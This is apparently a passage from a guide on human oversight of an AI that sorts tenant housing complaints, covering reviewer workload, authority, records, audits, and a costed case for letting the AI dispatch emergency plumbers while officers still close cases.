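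Time is the easiest condition to check. At six minutes each, an officer can review 70 complaints in a seven-hour day, so reviewing 300 in a day would take more than four officers. If the department can afford only one, she should review 70 well-chosen complaints, and the managers should admit that the other 230 are handled automatically. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Ben Green making the same point about people who oversee bans on Gmail accounts, who have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

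The officer's authority is harder to judge from the outside. She may have a "reject" button but avoid it because each rejection requires a written reason, while an approval takes one click. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove this difference. Managers also shouldn't set a target for how often she agrees with the AI, and she must be able to question the classification scheme as well as the label.

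The record protects both the tenant and the officer. The tenant can find out which facts the department relied on, and the officer can show that she asked for a visit and a manager refused. The department can also use the record, together with a blind check of a few complaints, to find weak reviews.

These conditions call for different work on the problem statement. The manager who signs it needs days rather than minutes, and a chance to examine the evidence before she sees the draft. She should be able to reject the ventilation explanation completely, even if the AI has already sorted 1,200 complaints under it. The table of objections and revisions from the feedback round can serve as the record.

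### When automation is the better choice

At two in the morning, a tenant reports on the department's website that water is coming through her ceiling. The AI labels her message an emergency leak and sends the on-call plumber without waiting for an officer's approval.

Suppose the AI does this 1,000 times a year and is right 850 times. Each wasted visit costs £80. Waiting for an officer to decide at eight in the morning would cause about £100 more water damage in each of the 850 flats. The department could also employ a night officer for £40,000 a year.

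| Who sends the plumber | Yearly cost, even if the officer makes no mistakes |
|---|---|
| The AI, at once | 150 wasted visits, £12,000 |
| An officer in the morning | Extra water damage, £85,000 |
| A night officer | Wages, £40,000 |

Full automation is clearly better here, and not only because mistakes do little harm. The council has already decided that emergency leaks justify an immediate visit, so the AI isn't setting priorities. The plumber finds out within hours whether the label was right. If the AI misses a leak, the message joins the morning queue, as it would have without the AI. The tenant can also phone a night line, where a person can send a plumber.

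The department still needs audits. The plumbers' reports show false alarms but not missed leaks, so an officer should also read a random share of the night messages that the AI didn't label as emergencies. She should check whether the AI misses emergencies more often when tenants write in poor English. A named manager should be responsible for the system and able to switch it off, for example if more than 30% of visits in a month are wasted. When a tenant's appeal succeeds, the manager should find out whether the same rule led to errors in other tenants' cases and correct those too.

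The same AI shouldn't be allowed to close complaints by itself. A plumber sent by mistake sees the dry ceiling and reports it, but if the AI wrongly closes a complaint about a leak, nobody visits the flat, and the department may take the tenant's silence as proof that the problem is solved. The department can therefore let the AI send plumbers and still have an officer decide whether to close each case.
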